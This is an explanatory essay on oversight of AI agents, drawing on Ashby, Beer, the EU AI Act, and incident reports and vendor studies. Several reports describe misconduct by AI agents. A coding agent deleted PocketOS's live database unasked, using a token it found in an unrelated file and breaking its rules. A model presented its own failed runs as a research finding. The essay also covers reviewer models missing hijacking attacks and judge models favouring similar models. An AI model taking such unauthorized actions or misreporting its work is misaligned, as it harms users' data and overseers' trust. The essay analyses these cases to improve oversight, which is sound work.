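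These rules apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. One group, listed in Annex III, is defined by use and includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Another consists of AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated tools for matching and ranking job candidates as an example of a high-risk use. An agent that manages a hardware shop's stock would probably fall outside both groups, even if it planned and started its own projects, because the classification depends largely on what a system is for. Under draft Commission guidelines, human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk category, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

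Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July. It will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and national procedures. Systems already in use on the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

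The same regulation relaxed a duty that covers all AI systems. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", but now they must take measures to support its development. If Bainbridge was right about classroom teaching, a training course alone would do little under either version. Article 14 doesn't require overseers to keep practising the task they supervise. Unless an employer treats Article 26's duty on competence as continuing, the skills of an overseer it trained properly in 2027 could fade by 2032.

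It is also hard to tell whether a company has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective, which depends partly on whether overseers understand the system and remain aware of their own bias. An inspector can confirm in a few minutes that a stop button works, but would need something like the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend to employers to find out whether the overseer would know when to press it. Article 14 also doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch.

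## Limits, filters and audits

An overseer who understands her agent still can't examine everything it does, so the organization has to reduce the variety that reaches her. It has three ways to do so. Limits make some actions impossible, filters select which events reach a person, and audits sample what the agent has already done.

The hardware shop's manager could set a limit by giving the agent a payment card that stops working at £500 a week. She could set up a filter by having the ordering software show her only the cancellations that affect trade customers. Or she could do an audit by reading ten of last week's emails, picked at random.

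A limit deletes rows from Ashby's table. The disturbances in those rows can't occur, so nobody needs a response to them. A filter keeps every row but hides most of them from the overseer, and a hidden disturbance can still do harm. An audit shows her a few rows after the outcomes have occurred.

Limits include permissions, budgets and isolated test environments, which are copies of a system where the agent can make mistakes without affecting the real one.

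### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent came from the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found that some login credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

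To do this it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realizing that it could also delete live data. In nine seconds, one command deleted the volume and the backups that Railway stored in it.

The first missing limit was on the token's permissions. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, partly contradicts him. Customers could already create tokens for a single project or environment, but the process didn't make that option obvious, and this token covered the whole account. Even a narrower token might not have saved the data. Managing a live service's domains would probably require access to the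 live environment, so the token could still have deleted the volume unless Railway also restricted which operations it could perform.

The second missing limit was a delay. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the company kept it for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. Deletion commands sent by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

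No reviewer could have stopped the nine-second deletion by watching. Crane was at his computer at the time, but he told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he realized something was wrong only when he started getting texts about systems going down. Hossain and colleagues found that people needed a median of 16 seconds to judge even the shortest approval prompt. A prompt that held the command until Crane answered would have given him time, but the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and Aquino reports that the volume had the same name in the test and live environments. The 48-hour delay would have helped him most, because he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, long before the delay would have ended.

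Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data, which took 30 minutes once its chief executive stepped in, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

Other agents have done similar damage. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Fortune (2026) describes how an engineer's setup mistake on a new laptop led Claude Code to confuse a live website with duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent erased a database holding years of course data, which the engineer later recovered with his hosting provider's help. A boundary between test and live systems protects the live one only if it is set up correctly.

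### Rules written into the prompt

PocketOS's project settings and Cursor's own instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but the agent went ahead with the deletion. When Crane demanded an explanation, it produced a list of the rules it had broken. He called this a confession, but a language model generated the list afterwards in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. Crane concluded that such instructions are advisory and that enforcement has to happen in the systems the agent connects to.

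Written rules might still improve an agent's routine work. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, drew on 321 sources to design a framework for organizations of "autotelic" agents, which generate and pursue their own goals. They condensed part of it into a procedure of about 5,200 characters and placed it before an agent's task. But the agents in the experiment didn't choose their own goals. The experiment used CHI-Bench, a set of 75 healthcare administration tasks in a simulated office with 20 apps and a handbook of 1,290 documents. An agent passes a task only if the system's final state meets every required check.

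They ran each model with and without the procedure, once per task.

| Model | Kind of task | Passed without the procedure | Passed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Asking an insurer to approve treatment | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Asking an insurer to approve treatment | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Kimi 2.7-code | Asking an insurer to approve treatment | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
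| GPT-5.6-sol | Asking an insurer to approve treatment | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Reviewing requests for the insurer | 2 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Coordinating patients' care | 6 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen3.6 (a smaller open model) | Requests and reviews together | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The smaller model did better, passing 4 of 20, with a single sentence telling it to re-read every change and confirm that the system had saved it. The difference is small enough to be chance. Johnson and Naimi suspect that a long procedure uses up capacity that a model needs for the task. That fits the results for the weaker models, but Johnson and Naimi haven't tested it by varying capacity directly.

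Specific guidance worked better than general rules on the treatment requests. Opus 4.8 passed 17 of 25 when given a description of what a finished case should contain, based on the case's own policy and published standards. It passed 12 when the case-specific facts were removed. The researchers had refined those facts by studying failures on the same 25 tasks, so the score of 17 may overstate how well the method works. The result also raises the fly laboratory's concern about putting the solution in the prompt, since somebody has to know what a finished case looks like in order to describe it.

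The wording of a rule could also cause mistakes. In some cases a software tool recommended submitting a request that the agent should have held back, and one model followed the recommendation every time. Its instructions were to drive each case to its correct final status. Giving the model permission to override the tool changed nothing. When Johnson and Naimi rewrote the instruction so that refusing, gathering more information and escalating also counted as finishing the job, the hardest of these tasks to fix went from a score of zero to a full pass.

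The experiment tested instructions, not enforced limits or human approval, and it measured how often agents finished a task correctly rather than how often they did something destructive. A rule in a prompt may make a bad action less likely, but the agent can still take it, and at PocketOS a single such action caused the damage.

### What a limit costs

An enforced limit removes useful actions along with harmful ones. If the shop's software had prevented the agent from cancelling any reorder, the agent would have kept ordering boiler valves, but it would also have had to keep ordering snow shovels in March. In the earlier example of twenty slow-selling products, cancelling was harmful for three, so a complete ban gives up a useful option on the other seventeen.

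The manager could ban cancellations only for products that plumbers buy. This would restrict the software much less, but she has to know that plumbers matter, and the software has to be able to identify which customers are plumbers. How well this kind of limit works depends on how accurate the underlying model of the shop is.

Agents respond to disturbances as well as causing them, so limiting an agent can also weaken the shop's regulation. The £500 cap prevents a ruinously large order of garden furniture, but it would also stop the agent from buying more grit and pipe insulation on the first night of a hard frost.

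A delay keeps the action available but makes it slower. The shop could hold the agent's emails to suppliers for two days, but then every urgent order would be two days late. A delay works only if somebody notices the mistake before it ends. PocketOS's customers noticed within minutes. No plumber would notice a cancelled reorder until the valves on the shelf had run out, which might take months.

### A filter at three thresholds

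Since limits can't safely cover everything, the remaining actions need some other check. Suppose an organization's agents take 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a filter flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. The overseer gets about 59 alerts, 9 for harmful actions and about 50 for harmless ones, and one harmful action passes unflagged.

She no longer has to review 94% of the actions, but fewer than one in six alerts is real. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces most of the alerts. The share of alerts that are real falls further as agents improve. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, she would still get about 51 alerts a day, and only about one in 56 would be real.

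A filter of this kind usually gives each action a score and flags those above a threshold. The table below shows the effect of moving the threshold, assuming that the scores of harmful and harmless actions follow two bell curves of equal width and that each alert takes five minutes to review. The middle row is the filter just described.

| Threshold | Harmful actions flagged, of 10 | Harmless actions flagged, of 990 | Alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Review time a day |
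|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7.3 | 10 | 17 | 42% | 1.4 hours |
| Middle | 9.0 | 50 | 58 | 15% | 4.9 hours |
| Low | 9.9 | 271 | 281 | 4% | 23 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds about 24 alerts for each extra harmful action flagged, and lowering it from middle to low adds about 250. Whether the extra alerts are worthwhile depends on the harm. A shop might use the high threshold for discounts and the low one for any action that deletes its records.

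The calculation so far assumes that the overseer judges every alert correctly. People still approved 24% of unsafe requests with the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. At that rate, the overseer would approve about two of the nine harmful actions flagged at the middle threshold. The filter missed the tenth, so about three of the ten would go ahead. The low threshold would need three full-time reviewers. If the extra false alarms reduced the share of flagged harmful actions they refused from 76% to below 69%, the organization would stop fewer harmful actions than at the middle threshold, at nearly five times the cost.

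A filter's usefulness also depends on whether it holds flagged actions for approval or only reports them. Holding them works like an approval prompt that appears 58 times a day instead of 1,000. If the filter only reports them, the agent may finish before the overseer can intervene. An alert about the PocketOS deletion would have reached Crane after the data was gone. Reporting is enough when problems develop slowly, as they often did in the factories monitored by Cyberstride, the software that sent exception reports in Chile's Project Cybersyn.

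### What the designers did not foresee

Measuring a filter's catch rate requires a collection of harmful actions to test it on, so the 90% covers only the kinds of harm that people already recognize. A filter could miss every instance of a new kind and still score 90%. In the shop, a filter that flags large discounts and large orders would have missed the cancelled boiler valves, because the order was small and nobody had thought a small order could be dangerous.

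Some harm comes only from a combination of actions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes two agents at one company. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a pending deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The company breaks the rules if information from the documents ends up in a message, and a filter that examines one action at a time can't detect that.

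Janssen proposes a record that shows what kind of thing each event involved (a confidential document, a message to traders) and how the events were related (the message drew on the document), because establishing a breach requires both. A log that shows only which actions took place, when, and whether the company permitted them can raise a suspicion but can't settle it, however well the company protects it from tampering. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions from three kinds of record, but has not yet reported results. Even the fullest record would not show that a person had read something on one screen and typed it into another.

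### Why one audit is not enough

An audit can find mistakes that no filter was designed to catch, provided the auditor chooses what to check independently of the filter. Suppose the filter passes roughly 940 actions a day, one of them harmful, and she checks a random 50. She has about a 5% chance of picking the harmful one each day, so on average she will find one every 19 working days, by which time about 19 will have gone through. That is slow, but it may be the only way the organization learns what its filter misses. Beer thought such checks important enough to give them their own channel in his viable system model, his account of the functions an organization needs to survive. They work only for mistakes that recur. A 5% sample will probably never include an action that happens once a year, and if that action destroys the database, the organization will notice the loss without an audit.

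Janssen observes that companies have often responded to agents by extending older instruments, such as audits at a single point in time. He argues that a single audit can't be the only oversight of agents that choose their paths as they run. He bases this on the law of requisite variety, since such an audit "acts once against a system that generates behavioural variety continuously". He notes that this is an application of the law, not a proof, and in a register of his own claims he grades it as a defensible inference that others could contest.

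The entropy version of the law shows why the caveat is justified. The auditor chooses her response on the day of the audit, so it carries no information about later disturbances unrelated to what she saw. She regulates those no better than the manager who always gives a refund. But an agent's later mistakes often resemble its earlier ones. If the auditor finds that the agent ignores who buys a product, and the manager changes its instructions, that single audit may prevent mistakes for years. Janssen's argument is therefore strongest for agents whose models, tools or projects keep changing, such as those that start their own projects.

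### The CASE framework

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes continuous regulation as the alternative. It cites Janssen's argument and divides the problem into four layers, each with its own discipline. Control theory covers the individual agent, and the theory of complex adaptive systems covers groups of agents that affect one another. Supervisory cybernetics, which includes Ashby's law, covers people working with agents. Engineering operations covers running the whole fleet.

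For people working with agents, they require that:

variety of the people × gain ≥ variety of the agents

The gain is the factor by which tools such as automated sorting, summaries and escalation rules extend what people can handle. The condition has to hold at the busiest moment, and an organization that can't meet it should not deploy the agents. Telukunta and colleagues also give a version in terms of entropy, but that version holds for any overseer, including one who approves everything, so their argument depends on the version with the gain.

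That version has a weakness, as the filter example shows. If the organization measures variety by counting actions, a filter that turns 1,000 actions into 58 alerts has a gain of about 17. An overseer who can review 60 alerts a day then meets the condition, since 60 × 17 is 1,020, but one harmful action still passes every day. A filter that discarded 94% of actions at random would have the same gain and would let through, on average, more than nine of the ten harmful actions. The condition can show that an overseer has too much to review, but an organization also needs to know what its filter discards.

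Their other main proposal is to keep a running count of the agents' errors instead of deciding once whether to trust them. The organization first sets a target, such as 99% good decisions. With 20,000 decisions a month, this leaves a monthly error budget of 200. The agents may do more without approval while plenty of the budget remains, and more of their decisions go to a person as it runs down.

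This is a sensible way to adjust a limit as evidence comes in, but the organization can count only the errors it finds. Suppose the agents make 200 harmful decisions in a month, which uses up the whole budget. The filter flags 180 of them, and reviewers wrongly approve 24% of those, so they catch about 137. Nearly a third of the budget then appears unused, and the agents get more freedom than their record justifies. The formula also counts all harmful decisions equally, so deleting a database would use up only 1 of the 200.

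The framework's practical advice is easier to accept. Telukunta and colleagues recommend spending caps that a gateway enforces outside the prompt, separate and narrow credentials for each agent, and a way to reverse what an agent has done. With these measures, each agent at PocketOS would have had its own token, and the company could have reversed the deletion. They also recommend regular drills, because they found in running such systems that stop controls and rollbacks stayed useful only when people practised using them.

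Their evidence comes from public documents. They classified 62 incidents and found that 51 involved more than one layer. They had expected many incidents to begin among groups of agents or in human supervision, but only 9 did, partly because their rule assigned each incident to the earliest layer that could have stopped it. AI models did the initial coding, and the first author settled disagreements. They also scored 35 companies' deployments and placed all of them at the lowest of five maturity levels, though they counted anything as absent if the company hadn't described it publicly. These studies support the idea that failures cross layers, but they don't compare organizations that use the framework with others, so they can't show that it prevents failures.

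Telukunta and colleagues also report that, on the platforms they have run, automating the release of new agents allowed the number of agents to grow as fast as people asked for them. The main constraint then became how quickly the organization could expand its oversight. Much of the improvement they propose in oversight would come from other AI systems, which would sort, investigate and summarize events before any person saw them.

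## Using machines to check agents

Other AI systems amplify a person's variety when they sort and investigate events before she sees them. She sets a standard, and they apply it to more cases than she could read. Ashby had a similar idea seventy years ago.

### Amplifying the power to select

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) argued that society's problems had outgrown human intelligence. He thought waiting for a genius would not help, because tests found few people with an IQ over 150 and nobody over 200. Ashby wanted a machine that would multiply intelligence as the steam engine had multiplied physical power. By 1956 a workman might have a thousand horsepower available, although his own muscles supplied only about a tenth of one.

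In Ashby's view, solving a problem means selecting an answer. Producing ideas is easy, and even a kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube can do it. A child doodling symbols may write a true equation, but will write false ones just as readily. After learning some mathematics, the child stops writing the false ones.

A machine can amplify selection if the work happens in two stages. A gardener who wants to remove stones from soil chooses a sieve, and the sieve separates them. Ashby also imagines someone deciding which of two plumbers to telephone, Brown or Green. Choosing Green is a 1-bit selection, and a secretary then makes a 15.6-bit selection by finding Green's number among 50,000 in the directory.

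A machine can select something its designer did not build it to select, as Ashby's homeostat did. Its four needles had to stay near the centre, and when they strayed, the machine tried new internal settings from a table of random numbers until the needles settled. Ashby had chosen where the needles had to stay and supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings, but he had not worked out which of them would bring the needles back.

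This is consistent with the law of requisite variety, because the caller contributed only 1 bit and the rest came from the directory and the secretary's work. If the directory had listed the wrong number, the caller would have reached a stranger.

The person who sets the standard therefore has to include everything that matters. Ashby's example problem for the machine was to find a stable way of organizing society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. A machine given only those three conditions could settle on a society with a permanent curfew. Similarly, if the manager of the hardware shop tells a checker to block any plan that would leave less than £10,000 in the bank, the checker can protect her cash against trillions of possible plans but will still let the agent cancel the plumbers' boiler valves.

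### When checking costs less than producing

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so an overseer doesn't always have to do as much work as the agent. Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051. If they divide by each prime number in turn, they will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

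This is consistent with Ashby's view that producing is easy and selecting is hard, because producing a *good* answer includes selecting it. Each failed division was a check that ruled out a wrong answer, so finding the right one took 23 checks and confirming it took one more. Checking an answer takes less work than finding it only when there is a quick, reliable test.

Software developers often have one in the form of a test suite, a set of small programs that each run the software with a particular input and compare the result with an answer a person has specified. One test of the shop's till might confirm that refunding a £45 tap reduces the day's takings by £45. Suppose a developer spends 100 hours writing 400 tests, at 15 minutes each. A computer can then run them all on every change an agent makes. A person checking 1,000 changes by hand, at one minute per test, would need about 6,700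 hours.

Passing the tests shows only that the software gives the right answers in those 400 cases. The agent that measured a single fruit fly would have passed a test of its answer. Testing parts separately is also safe only if the parts don't affect one another, because it can miss harm that arises when they combine. Ashby's paper shows why people are tempted to do this. If a problem has a thousand parts with a hundred options each, testing every combination is hopeless, but testing each part separately takes only 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one a second.

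Judging whether a project was worth starting is much harder than checking an agent's arithmetic. Suppose a shop's agent opens talks with a garden furniture supplier, and the manager asks a second AI system to check the decision. The checker can confirm that the agent added up the costs correctly. But to decide whether the project was worthwhile, it has to estimate what the shop could have earned by using the same money and floor space for something else. That is at least as hard as proposing the project. Even in autumn, when the shop knows how much furniture it sold, it will never be able to find out how the alternatives would have done.

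*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that automated evaluators, including the most advanced models, agreed only weakly with scientists' ratings of AI-generated research ideas. The survey invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to judge ideas that language models had generated from their papers, and 6,749 responded. They rated the ideas on novelty, feasibility and likely truth, and said whether they would adopt them.

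A smaller model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the most advanced models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. This is amplification much as Ashby described it, since people supplied the standard and a machine learned to apply it. But the machine may also learn their biases. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and they cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. Their ratings also did not show which ideas would have been worth the work.

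AI systems seem to do better at assessing finished work. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors compared reviews of unpublished papers without knowing who had written each review. In most cases they preferred the AI's review to one by a well-paid human expert. But while a reviewer can find flaws in a paper by reading it, they can't tell from the paper what else the researchers could have studied.

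The research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it gave models its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those requiring judgment. One model ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on text length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A checker that looked only for arithmetic errors would have approved the report. In November, Epoch published results for six models, including newer versions of the two leaders. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

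### Anthropic's automatic reviewer

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic reviewer called auto mode, itself a Claude model, the default in Claude Code on its main subscription plans. Fixed rules first allow routine actions such as reading files. The reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no decision on the rest and gives anything it flags a second, more careful check. When it blocks an action, the agent tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

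Anthropic tested the reviewer on the same dangerous commands it had shown to 1,053 paid testers. The reviewer blocked 937 of the commands (89%), while the testers blocked 143 (13.6%). The reviewer's success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Having an inattentive person check commands after an automatic reviewer adds very little. If each command had needed approval from both the testers and the reviewer, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the reviewer alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

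Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how harmful each action was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different kinds of work. The sample also left out harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

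A third test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, measured how often attackers could hijack an agent through material it read. All 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode, so auto mode's reviewer had almost no successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI's reviewer made a bigger difference, reducing the rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

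Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned all these tests. It also advertises that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The paid testers had nothing at stake. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people with the best approval prompt refused 76% of unsafe requests, though half the requests they saw were unsafe. The gap of 75 percentage points in Anthropic's experiment therefore probably overstates the machine's advantage over a careful, well-informed person.

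Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier account of building the reviewer. In Anthropic's tests on real actions by Claude agents, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 actions were harmful, it would block about 8 harmful actions and 4 harmless ones. The middle-threshold filter in the earlier example caught 9 harmful actions but raised 50 false alarms. Anthropic added that switching to auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for someone who already checked every action carefully.

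In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, for example by treating a general request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite its history. A reviewer can easily check whether an action deletes something, but users often put only some of their wishes in writing. The shop manager never told anyone that the boiler valves mattered, so a reviewer would have had no instruction to compare the cancellation with.

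### Who checks the checker

A person can test an automatic reviewer on a sample of actions she already knows to be dangerous, without examining every action it flags. An organization that uses such a reviewer to catch its agents' mistakes therefore doesn't necessarily need a second reviewer to check the first, and a third to check the second.

Suppose an expert spends five hours writing 100 dangerous commands, at three minutes each, and the automated reviewer blocks 89 of them. It would probably block between 81% and 94% of all commands of that kind. The test takes five hours whether the agents perform a thousand actions a month or a million, so the chain of machines checking machines can end with a person.

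Outsiders can also supply the test. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which added synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks the reviewer had missed, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% applies to deliberately difficult attacks, not to everyday use.

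This answer to the regress is limited because the test result, like a filter's catch rate, covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of. The result also goes out of date when a developer changes either the agent or the checker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's testing points to a general decline in how easily other systems can monitor AI. An organization therefore has to repeat the test and keep somebody who knows enough to write a new one.

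### When agents and checkers make the same mistakes

A second checker helps most if it fails on different cases from the first. If two checkers each miss 11% of dangerous commands, together they will miss about 1.2% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 11% if they always make the same mistakes.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for the danger that agents built on the same model will all make the same mistake. They imagine a bank with five fraud-detection agents that share a model. Fraudsters find wording that the model misreads, so all five agents approve the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The fraud continues until human auditors notice it. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because companies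 often train on overlapping data with similar methods.

Research on existing models supports the concern. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. For example, two models that each get 10 of 100 questions wrong would share about one mistake by chance, so sharing six would suggest a common weakness. The study found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve, and that a model judging other models' work gives higher scores to models similar to itself.

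More capable models may not be fairer judges. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability didn't reduce a model's bias towards its own work and could increase it. This bias matters most when no independent test exists. A biased model can still run a test suite correctly, but it may overrate a project proposal that resembles one it would have written.

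Similar models don't always fail together, however. Anthropic's reviewer was a Claude model checking Claude agents, and it blocked 83% of the 52 actions that exceeded the user's authority. This may be because the reviewer and the agent had different information. Anthropic showed the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions but left out the agent's explanations, so that the agent couldn't persuade it to make a bad decision. But the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes any action that the agent, the reviewer and every person involved wrongly accepted.

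A checker that isn't a language model is likely to fail in different ways from the agents it checks. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. Other agents accept the figure, order the materials, reorganize the factory and book the lorries. If last year's sales were normal, a crude rule that stops any order more than three times the size of last year's would catch the mistake without relying on a model to read the chart.

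Reid and colleagues also warn that agents can conform to one another even when they have different weaknesses. Language models tend to agree with what they read, so when one agent states a mistake confidently, the others may repeat it and make it look better supported. An organization can reduce this risk by having each checker record its answer before it sees the others' and by assigning one checker to look for faults.

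### What the person can still regulate

Even if the checkers work well and fail independently, the manager may be regulating very little. Suppose the shop's agents take 1,000 actions in a day, the reviewer blocks 12, and the agents find acceptable alternatives without asking anyone. The manager does nothing that day, so her responses carry no information about the disturbances. The combined system of manager, agents and checkers may have requisite variety, but she contributed none of it. Her capacity to regulate is still that of one person, as Ashby said of dictators.

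Using machines to check agents is harmless for many purposes. The law of requisite variety doesn't require any particular part of a regulator to hold the variety. If the goal is to keep cash within its limits, it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine does it. The owner of a large shop already relies on staff whose decisions she never sees.

Adding more checkers won't help if they all apply the same wrong standard. If the manager has asked for less leftover stock and at least £10,000 in the bank, the agents can meet both conditions, and every checker can correctly report that they have, while the plumbers take their business elsewhere. Somebody has to realize that the number of returning plumbers is also an essential variable.

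The manager may need only a few bits a month to correct a standard, just as the caller needed only one to choose a plumber. But she has to base her corrections on the right information. If she hears only from the agents and their checkers, she will learn whether the agents are meeting her standard, but not what the standard leaves out. She needs at least one other source, such as a monthly count of trade customers at the till or regular conversations with the plumbers.

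## Beer's viable system model as a design for oversight

A shop manager who talks to plumbers to find out what her agents' instructions leave out is carrying out part of one of the five functions in Stafford Beer's viable system model. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) traced the idea to a year he spent as an army psychologist in charge of 180 young soldiers who could not read. Visitors found the unit extraordinary as a whole, and Beer began to suspect that individuals and organizations might survive by the same rules. After some thirty years of work on the idea, much of it in industry, he claimed that five functions are necessary and sufficient to make any system viable, by which he meant "capable of independent existence".

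### The five functions

Beer numbered the functions as Systems 1 to 5. They are jobs rather than departments, so one person in a small shop may do them all. They are easier to tell apart in a larger business, so suppose the hardware shop has grown into a chain of six shops with a small head office.

System 1 is operations, which includes both the work the organization exists to do and the management of that work on the spot. In the chain, System 1 is the six shops. The accounts department isn't part of System 1 because it supports the shops and sells no hardware.

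System 2 coordinates the operating units so that they don't disrupt one another. Suppose the shops share a warehouse that holds 100 bags of grit. On a frosty morning, two managers each see that 100 bags are available and promise customers 80, so the chain is 60 bags short. The following week, both cautiously promise 20, and 60 bags sit unsold. Each manager's decision was reasonable, but together they promised too much and then too little. A shared list on which each shop reserves its bags would prevent both mistakes.

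System 3 manages current operations. It allocates money and staff among the shops, agrees targets with them and holds them to account. As Schwaninger and Scheef note, what is best for the whole organization often differs from what is best for each unit. For example, the busiest shop may want to keep its plumbing expert when another shop needs him more.

Beer added System 3*, or "three star", an occasional direct check on the work itself, so that System 3 would not depend entirely on the shops' own reports. Schwaninger and Scheef include formal audits and special surveys in System 3*, but also managers wandering around and having coffee with the staff.

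System 4 studies the outside world and the future. Somebody in the chain has to notice that customers are replacing gas boilers with heat pumps and work out what plumbers will want to buy in five years. System 5 decides what the organization is for and settles conflicts between present and future needs. When the people in System 3 want to spend £50,000 on repairing shops and those in System 4 want to spend it on heat pump parts, System 5 has to choose.

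Ordinary reports pass up through these functions, and people summarize them on the way. An algedonic signal, named after the Greek words for pain and pleasure, is an alarm that bypasses the usual levels of management when lower levels have not solved a problem.

### A leaking valve

On Monday a plumber returns two leaking boiler valves to one of the shops. The shop refunds him, and if the trouble ends there, nobody else needs to know. On Tuesday three more valves come back. As part of System 2, the shop marks the batch as suspect on the stock list that all six shops use, so no other shop sends it replacements from the same batch.

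By Wednesday the operations manager at head office, who has the System 3 role, can see 14 returns from three shops. She stops sales of the batch and moves good valves from quiet shops to busy ones. The supplier blames the plumbers for fitting the valves badly. To check this claim, she sends a colleague to the warehouse to test 20 unopened valves, and six leak. This direct check is System 3*, and it gives her information that was missing from both the shops' reports and the supplier's certificates.

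The chain has a rule that the stock system texts the directors if a fault that could flood a customer's home is unresolved after 48 hours. On Friday morning the supplier is still arguing, so the system sends the text. The directors learn of the fault without waiting for the monthly report, in which 14 returns among 30,000 sales would have looked insignificant.

The directors, who perform System 5, ask the person who follows the market what the alternatives are. She has already found a more reliable manufacturer, but its valves would cost the chain an extra £9,000 a year. The operations manager objects that the money would have to come from staffing. The directors decide that the business depends on plumbers' trust and accept the cost.

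The directors then pass their one decision back down and leave dozens of others to people who know the plumbers. The operations manager changes the purchasing budget, someone updates the product codes, and the shops choose how to make amends to their own customers. One offers credit, while another sends its plumbing expert to help refit the valves.

### Why the centre can't decide everything

Suppose each shop makes 100 decisions a day that need some thought, with four possible responses to each. At 2 bits per decision, the six shops need 1,200 bits of response a day. A head office manager who spent two minutes on each decision could make 240 decisions, or 480 bits, in an eight-hour day. If the chain grew to 60 shops, she could make only 4% of their decisions. Head office could hire more managers, but they would need to know what the shop staff know and would have to coordinate with one another.

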